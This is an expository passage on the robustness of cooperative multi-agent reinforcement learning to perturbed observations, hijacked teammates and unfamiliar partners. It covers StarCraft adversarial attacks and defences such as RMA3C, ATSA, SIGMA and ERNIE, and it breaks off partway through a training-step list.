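# Robustness of cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning to perturbed observations and unseen partners

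## How cooperative policies are trained, and what can change after training

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. Cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning trains several agents at once and gives them one shared reward. Researchers intend it for robot swarms, self-driving cars, traffic routing and power grids, though much of the experimental work is done in games.

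Teams trained in this way can be very good at their task and still be fragile. A false observation for one agent, a fault in another, or a partner from a different training run can be enough to make cooperation break down. Robustness is the degree to which the team maintains its reward under such changes. Teams often lack it, mostly because of how the training problem is set up.

### One battle as a Dec-POMDP

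*The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues, 2019) introduced SMAC, a set of small battles in the video game StarCraft II. Each learning agent controls a single unit. In the battle 5m_vs_6m, five Marines controlled by learning agents fight six controlled by the game's scripted AI. Because they are outnumbered, the five have to fight better than the script to win. One basic technique is focus fire, in which several Marines shoot the same enemy until it dies and then move on to the next, without wasting shots on an enemy that is about to die anyway.

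The standard mathematical model of such a team is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. Its *state* $s_t$ is the true situation at time step $t$, which here means the positions and health of all eleven Marines, the delay before each allied Marine can fire again, and everyone's last action. No agent sees the state during the battle. Agent $i$ instead receives an *observation* $o^i_t$, which covers only a circle of radius nine around its own Marine. It gives the distance, relative position, health and type of each living unit inside the circle, the last actions of the allies among them, and some features of the terrain, so the agent cannot tell a teammate outside the circle from a dead one.

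Each agent then picks an *action* $a^i_t$. A Marine can move in four directions, stop, or attack one of the six enemies within its shooting range of six. A dead Marine has only a "no-op". That makes 12 actions per agent and $12^5 = 248{,}832$ combinations for the team. The joint action $\mathbf{a}_t$ moves the game to a new state with probability $P(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,\mathbf{a}_t)$ and produces a *shared reward* $r_t = R(s_t,\mathbf{a}_t)$, which all five agents receive regardless of who fired. In the settings given in *Multi-Agent Policy Transfer via Task Relationship Modeling* (2022), the reward is the damage done to the enemy at that step, plus 10 for each kill and 200 for winning.

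Because one observation shows so little, an agent bases its choice on its *history* $h^i_t = (o^i_0, a^i_0, \dots, o^i_t)$. Its policy $\pi^i(a^i\mid h^i)$ gives the probability of each action after each history, and training searches for the joint policy $\pi$ with the highest expected return,

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^t r_t\Big],$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Amato (2024), in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, warns that policies using only the latest observation can be arbitrarily worse than policies with memory. How much memory matters varies from battle to battle. Samvelyan and colleagues found that agents could do without it on an easy map, but needed it on a harder one, where three units must retreat from five pursuers while still shooting at them.

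### Training together, acting apart

Centralised training with decentralised execution uses information that is available in a simulator but that the agents will lack later. During training, the learning algorithm reads the full state and every agent's history. Each policy takes in only its own agent's history, so the trained Marines can fight without a central controller. Amato describes this as the most common arrangement in the field. Researchers often use three algorithms of this kind as backbones, the base methods to which they add defences.

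QMIX is the work of Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues (2018), in *QMIX*. Each agent has a network that scores its actions, $Q_i(h^i,a^i)$, and a mixing network combines the chosen scores into an estimate $Q_{tot}$ of the team's return. The mixing weights depend on the state but can never be negative, which guarantees

$$\frac{\partial Q_{tot}}{\partial Q_i}\ \ge\ 0 \quad\text{for every agent } i.$$

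Raising one agent's score therefore never lowers the team's. If each Marine takes its own highest-scoring action, the team maximizes $Q_{tot}$ by comparing 60 scores instead of 248,832 combinations. But this constraint also prevents QMIX from exactly representing cases where one agent's best action depends on what the others do at the same moment, such as picking a common target.

MADDPG, from Lowe, Wu and colleagues (2017) in *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments*, gives each agent an actor and a critic. The actor $\mu_i$ maps the agent's own observation to an action, usually a continuous one such as a force. The critic $Q_i$ estimates how good that action is from the observations and actions of all agents. Training adjusts the actor to raise the critic's estimate, and the critic is discarded when training ends. The critic uses every agent's actions because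 the environment seems to change, from one agent's point of view, whenever another agent learns. Once all the actions are known, the next state no longer depends on the policies that produced them. Amato says MADDPG is no longer widely used, since newer methods often do better. It is still used in robustness research on continuous control, for instance in the large comparison by Li, Mao and colleagues (2025) in *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*.

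MAPPO adapts Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a popular single-agent algorithm, to teams. PPO compares the new policy with the old one through the ratio $\rho = \pi_{new}(a\mid h)/\pi_{old}(a\mid h)$ and maximises

$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \text{clip}(\rho,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A\big),$$

where the advantage $A$ measures how much better an action was than the policy's average and the clipping removes the incentive to change the policy too far in one update. Yu, Velu and colleagues (2021), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games*, gave the value function, which PPO needs only during training, access to information about the whole battle. On 5m_vs_6m their MAPPO teams reached a median win rate of 89.1%, against 75.8% for QMIX. A version whose value function had only local observations came close, at 87.5%.

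### Why the agents come to rely on each other

All three methods learn from games in which every teammate follows its current learned policy, apart from some random exploration (in Samvelyan and colleagues' runs, on 5% of each agent's moves for most of training). The score that a QMIX agent learns for "shoot enemy 3" is therefore the value of that shot when the other four Marines act as they usually do in that situation. The training games include very few examples of the same shot when two of the four are firing elsewhere.

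According to *Learning Robust Multi-Agent Policies via Selective Adversarial Fault Induction* (Mguni, Sun and colleagues, 2025), most successful methods assume that agents reliably carry out the actions their policies prescribe, so each can form expectations about teammates whose actions it may not see. Focus fire depends on those expectations. The Marines choose targets simultaneously and without a message channel, so they can agree only by reading the situation in the same way. As *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out, they need consistent views of the target's health and location; if a disturbance makes different enemies look weakest to different agents, they split their fire. One agent's false reading can also affect its teammates. The agent's odd behaviour changes the state, which changes what its teammates observe, and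 their histories drift away from anything they met in training.

Centralised training probably does not cause agents' reliance on their training partners. In *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) studied agents that learned separately, each treating the others as part of its environment, and found that these agents also overfitted to the policies they had trained alongside. The overfitting was worse when agents could see less of the environment. Parameter sharing, often used in SMAC experiments to make training more efficient, further reduces the variety of training partners because every teammate is a copy of the same network.

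This reliance on teammates is correct under the training objective. Teammates never fail in the training environment, so a Marine that held back in case one did would earn less reward. A defence has to change either the training environment or the objective.

### Six ways the situation can change

A threat model specifies what may change, who chooses the change, and how the team can respond. In most of this research, policy parameters stay fixed after training, so a team can adapt only through its agents' histories. For example, an agent with memory may respond to a teammate that has stopped shooting if training gave it some reason to learn a response.

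| Disturbance | What changes | Who chooses the change | Can a fixed policy adapt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbed observations | What one or more agents see; the true state stays as it was | Chance, or an attacker with a limit on the size of the change | With difficulty, because the false readings enter the agent's own history |
| Perturbed or hijacked actions | What an agent does | Chance, or an attacker, up to full control of the agent | The other agents can, from what they see it do |
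| Missing teammates | One or more agents are absent or inert | A breakdown, or the experimenter | Yes, if the others can tell absence from distance |
| Changed team composition | The number or type of agents | Whoever assembles the team, before the task starts | Only if its network accepts the new team at all |
| Unfamiliar partners | The policy of a teammate that still pursues the shared reward | The partner's own training, or a human partner | Yes, and the partner may adapt too |
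| Unfamiliar opponents | The policy of the other side | The opponent, whose interests conflict with the team's | Yes, but the opponent may adapt against it |

Li and colleagues disturbed agents' observations in three ways. They added random Gaussian noise, used a "greedy" attack that finds a harmful change at the current step from the gradients of the agent's own network, and trained an attacker by reinforcement learning over whole episodes. They applied each disturbance either to all agents within a small limit ($\epsilon = 0.1$) or to one agent within a larger limit ($\epsilon = 0.2$). In the Marines' battle, such an attacker might raise the weakest enemy's health reading in one agent's view without changing the enemy's actual health.

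To perturb actions, they replaced an agent's policy $\pi$ with the mixture $\epsilon\hat\pi + (1-\epsilon)\pi$, where $\hat\pi$ is random or hostile. At $\epsilon = 1$ the agent is fully hijacked. *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Mutual Information Regularization* (2023) uses a list $\phi$ of zeros and ones to mark which agents the adversary controls. Five Marines allow 31 such lists with at least one adversary, so a defence that trains against each case separately soon requires a lot of computation. Mguni and colleagues also let the timing of faults vary. Their "Switcher", a further learning agent, decides at every step whether a fault occurs and in which agent. It is penalized for each fault, so it learns to cause them when they do the most harm.

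A missing Marine is a milder problem than a hostile one, but the remaining Marines cannot distinguish a dead teammate from a distant one. They have some practice with losing teammates because Marines die in ordinary training battles, but they have never started a battle with only four. Changing the composition of the teams can also cause a more basic failure. A network trained on 5m_vs_6m has one attack output for each of the six enemies, so it has no output for attacking a seventh. Experiments on changing teams therefore need an architecture that accepts a variable number of units.

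Unfamiliar partners may be as skilled as the old ones but follow different conventions. Suppose one team has learned to shoot the weakest enemy first and another the nearest. Both conventions can win, but a team that mixes agents from the two divides its fire. With opponents, the problem is too little variety in training. SMAC's enemy always follows the same script, and Lowe and colleagues warned that agents can learn a strong policy that overfits to their competitors and may fail when those competitors change strategy. They proposed training each agent as an ensemble of sub-policies and drawing one at random for each episode, so that all agents have to cope with varied behavior.

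*Distributionally Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Robust Value Factorization* (2026) lists other disturbances, including perturbed communication and uncertainty about the model itself. Model uncertainty covers changed rewards or changed dynamics, such as a heavier robot.

### Average-case and worst-case robustness

Write $u$ for one particular disturbance, $\mathcal{U}$ for the set of those allowed, and $J(\pi,u)$ for the team's expected return when $u$ occurs. Given a probability distribution $p$ over $\mathcal{U}$, average-case robustness is

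$$J_{avg}(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{u\sim p}\big[J(\pi,u)\big],$$

which is the form that Li and colleagues use as their definition. (They keep it apart from resilience, the ability to recover once a disturbance is over.) Worst-case robustness is

$$J_{worst}(\pi)=\min_{u\in\mathcal{U}} J(\pi,u).$$

Average and worst-case return can rank policies in opposite orders. A policy with returns of 18, 17 and 1 under three equally likely disturbances has an average of 12 and a worst case of 1. A second policy with a return of 11 under each disturbance has a lower average but a much higher worst case. The average suits disturbances from faults or noise, while the worst case is more relevant when an intelligent attacker chooses them.

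For hijacked agents the minimum runs over the adversary's policies $\pi_\alpha$. *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Mutual Information Regularization* combines both definitions in the defenders' goal,

$$\max_\pi\ \Big[\,V_\pi(s)+\mathbb{E}_{\phi}\big[\min_{\pi_\alpha}V_{\pi,\pi_\alpha}(s,\phi)\big]\Big],$$

where $V$ is the expected return from state $s$. The first term is the return without an attack. The second averages over which agents the adversary controls and takes the worst over how it uses them.

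Because the defenders' policies are fixed at deployment, the adversary can treat them as part of the environment and learn to beat them with ordinary reinforcement learning. Experimenters train such adversaries to estimate the team's worst-case return. Any error in this estimate makes the team look more robust than it is, because a poorly trained adversary doesn't reduce the return to its true minimum.

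### Entropy, KL divergence and mutual information

Several defences add a regulariser to the objective, a term that measures how random a policy is or how strongly its actions depend on what the agent has seen. Most of these regularisers are based on three quantities from information theory. All logarithms here are natural.

*Entropy* measures how random a distribution is:

$$H(X)=-\sum_x p(x)\ln p(x).$$

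With 12 actions, a policy's entropy ranges from 0, if it always takes the same action, to $\ln 12\approx 2.48$, if it chooses all 12 with equal probability.

The *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* measures how far one distribution $P$ departs from another, $Q$:

$$D_{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_x P(x)\ln\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}.$$

The KL divergence between two action distributions is zero when they are identical and positive otherwise. Suppose a Marine attacks the left enemy with probability 0.9 and the right one with probability 0.1, and a perturbed observation changes both probabilities to 0.5. The divergence of the first distribution from the second is about 0.368, and the divergence of the second from the first is about 0.511. Because the order matters, KL divergence is not a distance in the usual sense.

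*Mutual information* measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another:

$$I(S;A)=\sum_{s,a}p(s,a)\ln\frac{p(s,a)}{p(s)\,p(a)}=\mathbb{E}_{s}\big[D_{KL}\big(p(a\mid s)\,\|\,p(a)\big)\big].$$

In the second form it is the average divergence between what the agent does after a particular signal and what it does overall. Let the signal $S$ report that the left or the right enemy is weaker, each with probability ½, and let the action $A$ be to attack left or right. If the agent always follows the signal, only two of the four combinations occur, each with probability ½, while $p(s)p(a)=\tfrac14$ for both. Hence

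$$I(S;A)=2\times\tfrac12\ln\frac{1/2}{1/4}=\ln 2\approx 0.693.$$

If the agent ignores the signal, $p(s,a)=p(s)p(a)$ for every combination, so every logarithm is $\ln 1 = 0$ and the mutual information is 0. This holds whether the agent always attacks left (entropy 0) or tosses a coin (entropy $\ln 2$), so low mutual information and high entropy are different properties. An agent that follows the signal nine times in ten has mutual information of 0.368, between the values for ignoring the signal and always following it.

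An attacker who can flip the signal fully controls the first agent's choice but has no control over the second's. However, the second agent can no longer use the signal to focus fire with its teammates.

### The benchmarks

SMAC contains 14 battles, which *SMACv2* (2022) divides into symmetric ones with equal armies, asymmetric ones in which the enemy has extra units, and "micro-trick" battles that require one particular tactic. The usual score is the percentage of battles won. Yu and colleagues' best version of MAPPO had a median win rate above 84% on each of the 23 maps they tried, so there is plenty of room for a disturbance to lower the score.

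Hanabi is a cooperative card game for two to five players, who see everyone's cards except their own. They use a limited supply of hints to help one another play cards in the right order. A perfect score is 25, and Yu and colleagues' MAPPO teams averaged 23.89 with two players and 23.04 with five. Those players had trained together, so they could develop private meanings for their hints.

The simplified version of Overcooked used for research puts two cooks in a cramped kitchen, where they fetch ingredients, cook soup and deliver it for shared points. The cooks can block each other or divide the work badly. A person can easily take the place of one cook, which makes the game a natural test of play with human partners.

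## Corrupting what one agent sees in StarCraft

A team that wins almost every StarCraft battle can lose all of them when an attacker falsifies what one unit sees. Lin, Dzeparoska and colleagues (2020) showed this in *On the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* with a QMIX team on the SMAC map 2s3z, where two long-range Stalkers and three close-range Zealots fight an identical army controlled by the game. Without the attack, the team won 99.8% of its games according to the paper's results table, or 98.9% according to its abstract. The win rate fell to 0% when the attacker altered one Stalker's observations, without changing the other four units' observations, any of the five policies or the true state of the battle.

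Lin and colleagues fixed the victim in advance, arguing that an attacker may get into one machine in a distributed system but not all of them. Their attacker needs practice games against the team and access to the victim's observations and network parameters, but not its teammates'.

### Choosing a harmful action

A Stalker's wrong action may not hurt the team, for instance if it shoots one of two equally weak enemies instead of the other. So the attacker has to find out which actions do lasting damage, whereas an attack on an image classifier succeeds as soon as the classifier gives a wrong label. QMIX's estimate of the team's return, $Q_{tot}$, is a poor guide to which actions these are, because QMIX learns it on the assumption that every agent picks its best action, and the estimate becomes inaccurate when one agent misbehaves.

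Lin and colleagues trained a separate policy to choose the victim's actions. With the teammates' policies fixed, this is a single-agent problem:

$$\min_{\pi^v}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t R_t\Big],$$

where $\pi^v$ is the policy that picks the victim's actions and $R_t$ is the team's reward. They solved it with a deep Q-network (DQN), a standard method that learns a score for each action. To test the choice of action by itself, they first gave the attacker direct control of the Stalker and played 500 games with each method.

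| How the attacker chooses the Stalker's action | Average team reward | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 20.00 | 99.80% |
| At random | 11.10 | 3.40% |
| Lowest $Q_{tot}$ | 10.58 | 1.41% |
| Lowest score in the Stalker's own network | 10.52 | 1.00% |
| Learned policy | 9.39 | 0% |
| Learned policy with a penalty for hard-to-induce actions | 9.35 | 0% |

Even when one Stalker acts randomly, the team loses nearly all the games it would otherwise win. The two armies are equal, so a team with one useless Stalker is effectively fighting five units with four. Lin and colleagues hypothesized that the cooperation that makes these teams strong also makes them vulnerable to one member's failure. But their comparison doesn't include a team that starts without the Stalker, so it doesn't separate the effect of losing one fighter from the effect of disrupting the other four.

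In the replays, when the attacker always chose the action with the lowest score, the Stalker walked out of the enemy's sight and stayed hidden even after its team had lost. Under the learned policy, it also left at once and hid, sometimes luring teammates away, but when its team was almost defeated it moved towards the enemy and got itself killed.

### Building the false observation

Once the attacker has a target action, it needs an observation that makes the Stalker's network give that action the highest score. The Stalker's observation consists of 96 numbers between −1 and 1. The simplest gradient attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), changes all of them in one step:

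$$\tilde o = o + \epsilon\,\text{sign}\big(\nabla_o L(o)\big),$$

where $L$ is the loss for the action the network would otherwise choose and $\epsilon$ is the size of the change. FGSM pushes the network away from its preferred action without aiming at any other. It left the team winning 28.7% of its games, far more than when the Stalker acted at random. An iterated version that aimed at the lowest-scoring action brought this down to 7.33%.

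Aiming is difficult because a single feature often moves the scores of all actions in the same direction. If the Stalker's own health reading goes up, every action may look better and their order stays the same. Lin and colleagues therefore adapted the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), which concentrates on the few features with the most effect. Their version changes two features $i$ and $j$ together. For a target action $t$ it computes

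$$\alpha_{ij}=\frac{\partial Q_t}{\partial o_i}+\frac{\partial Q_t}{\partial o_j},\qquad \beta_{ij}=\sum_{k\neq t}\Big(\frac{\partial Q_k}{\partial o_i}+\frac{\partial Q_k}{\partial o_j}\Big),$$

and discards every pair for which $\alpha_{ij}$ and $\beta_{ij}$ have the same sign. Among the rest it takes the pair with the largest $-\alpha_{ij}\beta_{ij}$, so that the change raises the target's score while lowering the others. It repeats this until the target comes out on top or it runs out of attempts. The step size starts small and grows only if the attack fails.

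Choosing the most harmful action doesn't help an attacker who can't make the victim take it. With a small fixed step, the team still won 83% of its games when attacks aimed at the learned policy's targets, but only 2% when they aimed at the lowest-scoring action. Lin and colleagues therefore added a penalty $\lambda d^2$ to the attacker's training loss, where $d$ is the gap between the victim's scores for the target and for its preferred action. With this penalty and the adjustable step, false observations reduced the team's reward by 10.62, almost as much as direct control of the Stalker (10.65).

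On average, this attack changed the observation by 8.33 in the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute changes over all features. The attack concentrates its changes, and this total is enough to push four features from one end of their range to the other, so a few enemies' positions or health readings could be completely false. Spread evenly over 96 features, the same total would change each by less than 0.09. Because 8.33 is an average and not a limit on each step, it is hard to compare with later experiments that cap the change to each feature.

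### How the damage reaches the other four

Lin and colleagues left the teammates' observations accurate, so the false reading can affect them only through the Stalker's actions. When the Stalker walks away, the enemies that would have shot at it shoot at its teammates instead. The teammates still choose actions using scores they learned in games where both Stalkers fought.

*Towards Comprehensive Testing on the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) attacked the observations of QMIX and MAPPO teams in StarCraft and found that the agents acted fairly normally but failed to cooperate. A monitor that checks each agent separately for odd actions could miss such an attack. MAPPO was somewhat more robust than QMIX, although the two use the same network for each agent. The paper suggests that the centralized part of training might explain the difference.

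### Random noise, gradient attacks and learned attackers

Random noise doesn't depend on how the agent will respond to the observation, so some of the changes do no harm and others partly cancel out. A one-step gradient attack is optimized only for its effect on the agent's current action, while a learned attacker is also trained on the later consequences. Lin and colleagues' attack uses reinforcement learning to choose a target action and gradients to find an observation that leads the agent to take it.

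Han, Su and colleagues (2022), in *What is the Solution for State-Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning?*, compared random noise with learned attackers in a simple two-dimensional world. In one task, three agents have to cover three landmarks without colliding. Rewards are negative, so scores closer to zero are better. MADDPG averaged −389 undisturbed, −488 with random noise and −538 with learned attackers, while MAPPO averaged −382, −524 and −572. MAPPO scored better than MADDPG only when undisturbed, so its advantage over QMIX in StarCraft does not make it robust in general. The learned attackers did more harm than noise even though they had been developed against other agents. Attackers trained directly against MADDPG or MAPPO might have done more harm.

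### When no policy is best in every state

In a Dec-POMDP, the probability of each observation in each state is fixed, but an attacker who adapts to the team changes these probabilities. Han and colleagues define a *state-adversarial Markov game*, in which each agent $i$ has its own adversary. The adversary knows the true state $s$ and shows the agent a state $\rho^i$ from a permitted set, which always includes the true one. The agent acts on $\rho^i$, but the game continues from $s$. If the adversaries never changed their joint policy $\chi$, the game would be an ordinary Dec-POMDP.

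For any fixed team policy there is a best attack. The adversaries together face a single-agent problem whose reward is the negative of the team's, and such problems have an optimal solution when states and actions are finite. The agents have no such guarantee, as Han and colleagues show with a game of two agents, two actions and two states:

- In $s_1$ the agents earn 1 if their actions match, and then move to $s_2$. If the actions differ they earn nothing and stay.
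- In $s_2$ they earn 1 if their actions differ, and stay. If the actions match they earn nothing and move to $s_1$.

Each adversary may show its agent either state. Without adversaries, the agents choose the same action in $s_1$ and different actions in $s_2$, which earns 1 at every step. With a discount factor of 0.99, the return is $1/(1-0.99)=100$. Adversaries that swap the two states reduce the return to zero.

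| Joint policy | Worst-case return from $s_1$ | Worst-case return from $s_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Match on seeing $s_1$, differ on seeing $s_2$ | 0 | 0 |
| Always differ | 0 | 100 |
| Always match | 50.25 | 49.75 |
| Choose at random | 50 | 50 |

A policy that was best in both states would need a worst-case return of 100 from $s_2$, since agents that always choose differently achieve that. Its agents would have to choose differently in $s_2$ whatever the adversaries showed them, including when both saw $s_1$. But then they would also choose differently when they were in $s_1$ and saw it correctly, and would earn nothing, while random choice earns 50. So no policy is best in both states.

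Choosing actions at random protects the agents because it makes the mutual information between observation and action zero. Adversaries then can't influence the agents' actions by corrupting their observations, but the team earns only half the return it could earn without adversaries.

The size of this sacrifice depends on the agents having no memory. If they could see and remember their rewards, they could match until they earned one, infer that they had just moved to $s_2$, and differ from then on. Their return would be 100 from $s_1$ and 99 from $s_2$, whatever the adversaries showed them. Even then, no policy would reach 100 from both states, but the loss would be a single step's reward.

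Nash equilibrium, the usual alternative to an optimal policy in game theory, has a similar problem. Here it would require that, from every state, no agent could raise the return and no adversary could lower it by changing only its own policy. Han and colleagues prove that each state has such an equilibrium on its own. However, they also show that some games have no equilibrium that holds in all states, because two states can produce the same observation while their equilibria require different responses to it.

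He, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with State Uncertainty*, recover an equilibrium by making stronger assumptions. In their game, an adversary picks an action $b$, and a perturbation function $f$ uses it to turn the true state $s$ into the false state $f(s,b)$. They assume finitely many states and actions, bounded rewards, rules that stay the same over time and a reward that all agents share. They also assume that $f$ is one-to-one for any given state, so different adversary actions produce different false states. They take this to mean that an adversary that always makes the same choice in a given state only shuffles the states' labels. Han and colleagues likewise describe the condition as a one-to-one mapping by the adversary's policy.

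Shuffling labels loses no information, since if the adversaries always swapped $s_1$ and $s_2$, the agents could learn to read each as the other. But a one-to-one $f$ does not by itself stop an adversary from showing $s_1$ in both states, and then the agents' observations no longer distinguish the two. Real sensor errors have the same effect whenever two true positions can give the same reading, so the condition probably excludes many practical cases.

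Han and colleagues instead give up on being best in every state. Their *robust agent policy* weights the worst-case return from each state by the probability of starting there:

$$\pi^*\in\arg\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_{s_0}\big[\min_\chi V_{\pi,\chi}(s_0)\big].$$

Such a policy always exists when states and actions are finite. If the two-state game always starts in $s_2$, the optimal policy is for the agents to always choose different actions, which has a return of 100. If both starting states are equally likely, always choosing different actions, always choosing the same action and choosing at random all have a return of 50. The definition resolves conflicts between states only if the designer knows where the team will start.

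### Training against an observation attacker

The formula for the robust agent policy also suggests a way to train one. Han and colleagues' algorithm, RMA3C, gives each agent an adversary network that may shift every number in its observation by at most $d$. Training adjusts the agents' parameters to raise the return and the adversaries' parameters to lower it. This process isn't guaranteed to find the policy they proved exists, but the results were good. On the landmark task, RMA3C scored −401 under its learned attackers, compared with −516 for the best alternative. Under random noise, the scores were −390 and −479. RMA3C's score under attack was close to MADDPG's score without perturbations.

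In this test, though, RMA3C faced the same attackers it had trained against. A new attacker trained against the finished policy might find weaknesses that the old ones never exploited. The score under random noise is better evidence that the robustness extends to other perturbations, but random noise is a weak attack.

*Enhancing the Robustness of QMIX against State-adversarial Attacks* (2023) adapted four defences from single-agent learning to QMIX. One trains the agents on gradient attacks. Another penalizes policies that react sharply to small changes in observation, as ERNIE does. The other two use learned attackers. Alternating training with learned adversaries (ATLA) alternates between training the attacker against fixed agents and training the agents against a fixed attacker. PA-AD splits the attacker into a "director", which chooses how the agent's policy should change, and an "actor",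 which finds an observation that produces that change. This split resembles Lin and colleagues' two steps.

All training against an attacker shares a weakness that *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Adversary* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes as overfitting to the adversarial perturbations. An attacker that minimizes the team's reward tends to settle on whichever attack works best at the moment, so the agents learn to resist that attack and get little practice with others. This is the same problem as overfitting to training partners.

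Their reply, Adversarial Training with Stochastic Adversary (ATSA), rewards the attacker for staying unpredictable. Its director chooses how to disturb the agents' policies and pursues an objective of the form

$$\max_\sigma\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\big(-r_t+\alpha H(\sigma)\big)\Big],$$

where $\sigma$ is the director's policy, $H(\sigma)$ its entropy and $\alpha$ the weight on randomness. For a single choice between attacks, the solution picks each one with probability proportional to $e^{\text{damage}/\alpha}$. Take $\alpha=1$ and two attacks that cost the team 10 and 9.9. An ordinary attacker would always use the first, while the stochastic one uses it 52.5% of the time and the second 47.5%. If the second attack cost the team only 5, the director would choose it less than 1% of the time. So the agents face a mixture of attacks that are nearly as bad as the worst, and few harmless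 ones.

A generator then produces the false observations. An additional loss measures the difference between the director's target change in the agent's policy and the actual change, which addresses the problem of unreachable targets that Lin and colleagues met. The agents train alongside the director and the generator. Zhou and colleagues prove that the director's policy converges to a global optimum, and report that ATSA outperformed earlier methods on StarCraft and driving tasks under diverse perturbations and still performed well without any. But the entropy bonus only diversifies attacks within the allowed perturbations, so it gives the agents no practice with larger changes or with faults outside their observations.

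### Which agents matter most

Lin and colleagues attacked the same Stalker throughout, so their results do not show whether a Zealot would have been a better target. Li (2026), in *SIGMA*, cites Barta, Nagy and Gulyás (2025) for the finding that comparable impairments can affect the team differently depending on which agents have them. Li also asks whether the effects of independent noise on each agent depend on the team's structure.

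To measure this, Li ran the agents' networks twice from the same state and history, once with a clean observation and once with a noisy one, and recorded how much each agent's action scores changed. Li also grouped agents with similar observations. On 5m_vs_6m, the changes had an average correlation of 0.308 between agents in the same group and 0.076 between agents in different groups. On 8m_vs_9m, the figures were 0.346 and 0.265. With random groups of the same sizes, the difference almost disappeared. The average size of the change also varied more between the observation-based groups than between random ones in 92% of episodes on 5m_vs_6m and 93% on 8m_vs_9m.

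This is limited evidence about teamwork. Noise could affect agents with similar observations in similar ways even if they never cooperated, because their networks receive similar inputs. Because both runs start from the same state, the measurement also leaves out how one agent's wrong action changes the battle for the others. A large change in an agent's scores also does not necessarily make the team lose. To find the agents that matter most, an experimenter would have to corrupt each agent's observations in turn and compare the win rates.

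Li builds a defence called SIGMA on these findings. It periodically regroups the agents by the similarity of their observations, averages the encoded observations within each group, and uses attention to exchange information between groups. Each agent then acts on its own history and its group's summary. If the errors in a group of $n$ agents are independent and equally large, averaging divides their variance by $n$. As Li acknowledges, errors the agents share do not cancel. The correlation that motivates the grouping therefore also limits how much averaging can help.

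Li added Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every agent's observation and compared SIGMA with QMIX and with HYGMA, an earlier method that also groups agents.

| Map | Method | $\sigma=0$ | $\sigma=1.5$ | $\sigma=2.5$ | $\sigma=5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5m_vs_6m | QMIX | 79.87% | 35.64% | 40.00% | 11.87% |
| | HYGMA | 96.88% | 88.75% | 83.13% | 0.25% |
| | SIGMA | 95.63% | 94.37% | 90.00% | 66.25% |
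| 8m_vs_9m | QMIX | 83.13% | 82.26% | 65.89% | 16.25% |
| | HYGMA | 98.45% | 88.12% | 77.50% | 23.75% |
| | SIGMA | 97.24% | 95.00% | 91.87% | 94.37% |

SIGMA scored only about a percentage point below HYGMA without noise, and far above both HYGMA and QMIX at $\sigma=5$. But the comparison with QMIX is uneven. A QMIX agent acts only on its own observations, whereas a SIGMA agent also receives a summary of its teammates' observations, which would require a communication channel in a real deployment. An attacker who controlled one agent's view could use that channel to affect the rest of the agent's group directly, but Li tested only random noise.

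The 94.37% on 8m_vs_9m is also surprisingly high. If the observations range from −1 to 1, as in Lin and colleagues' experiment, noise with $\sigma=5$ is much larger than the observations, and averaging over all eight Marines would still leave noise with a standard deviation of about 1.8. Li also trained teams under this noise, which may explain part of the result. The agents may also have had some noise-free information, because SMAC separately lists the actions available to each unit, and an available attack shows that an enemy is in range. The noise did not change this list, at least in Li's paired measurements.

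## Penalising policies that react sharply to small changes in observation

An attacker who can change observations only slightly has little influence over a policy whose actions vary gradually with its observations. Bukharin, Li and colleagues (2023) used this idea to build ERNIE, a defence for teams, in *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Adversarial Regularization*. ERNIE adds a penalty to the training objective of an existing algorithm, such as MADDPG or MAPPO. The penalty grows when a small change in an agent's observation causes a large change in its behaviour.

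### Lipschitz policies

A policy is Lipschitz, or smooth, with constant $L$ if

$$\|\pi(\cdot\mid s)-\pi(\cdot\mid s')\|_1\ \le\ L\,\|s-s'\|$$

for every pair of inputs $s$ and $s'$. The left side adds up the changes in probability over all actions. It is 0 when the two distributions are the same and 2 when they have no action in common.

Suppose a Marine should attack the weaker of two enemies, and let $x$ be the left enemy's health minus the right enemy's. A sharp policy that always attacks the weaker enemy switches completely as $x$ crosses zero, so it has no finite $L$. A graded policy might attack the right enemy with probability $1/(1+e^{-20x})$, which has $L=10$. At $x=0.05$, it attacks the right enemy 73% of the time. If an adversary changes the reading to $x=-0.05$, this probability falls to 27%, whereas the sharp policy would make the wrong choice every time. However, even with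 the correct reading, the graded policy attacks the wrong enemy 27% of the time.

### The penalty and one training step

For agent $i$ with policy parameters $\theta_i$, the regulariser is the largest change in output that a perturbation of size $\epsilon$ or less can cause:

$$R(o^i;\theta_i)=\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} D\big(\pi_{\theta_i}(o^i+\delta),\ \pi_{\theta_i}(o^i)\big).$$

$D$ is the KL divergence for policies that output action probabilities. It is an ordinary distance between outputs for MADDPG's deterministic actors and for networks that score actions. Training minimizes the backbone's loss plus $\lambda$ times the sum of the agents' average penalties, where $\lambda$ sets the weight of smoothness relative to reward.

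One training step goes as follows:

1. The agents act in the undisturbed environment, and the algorithm collects their observations, actions and rewards.
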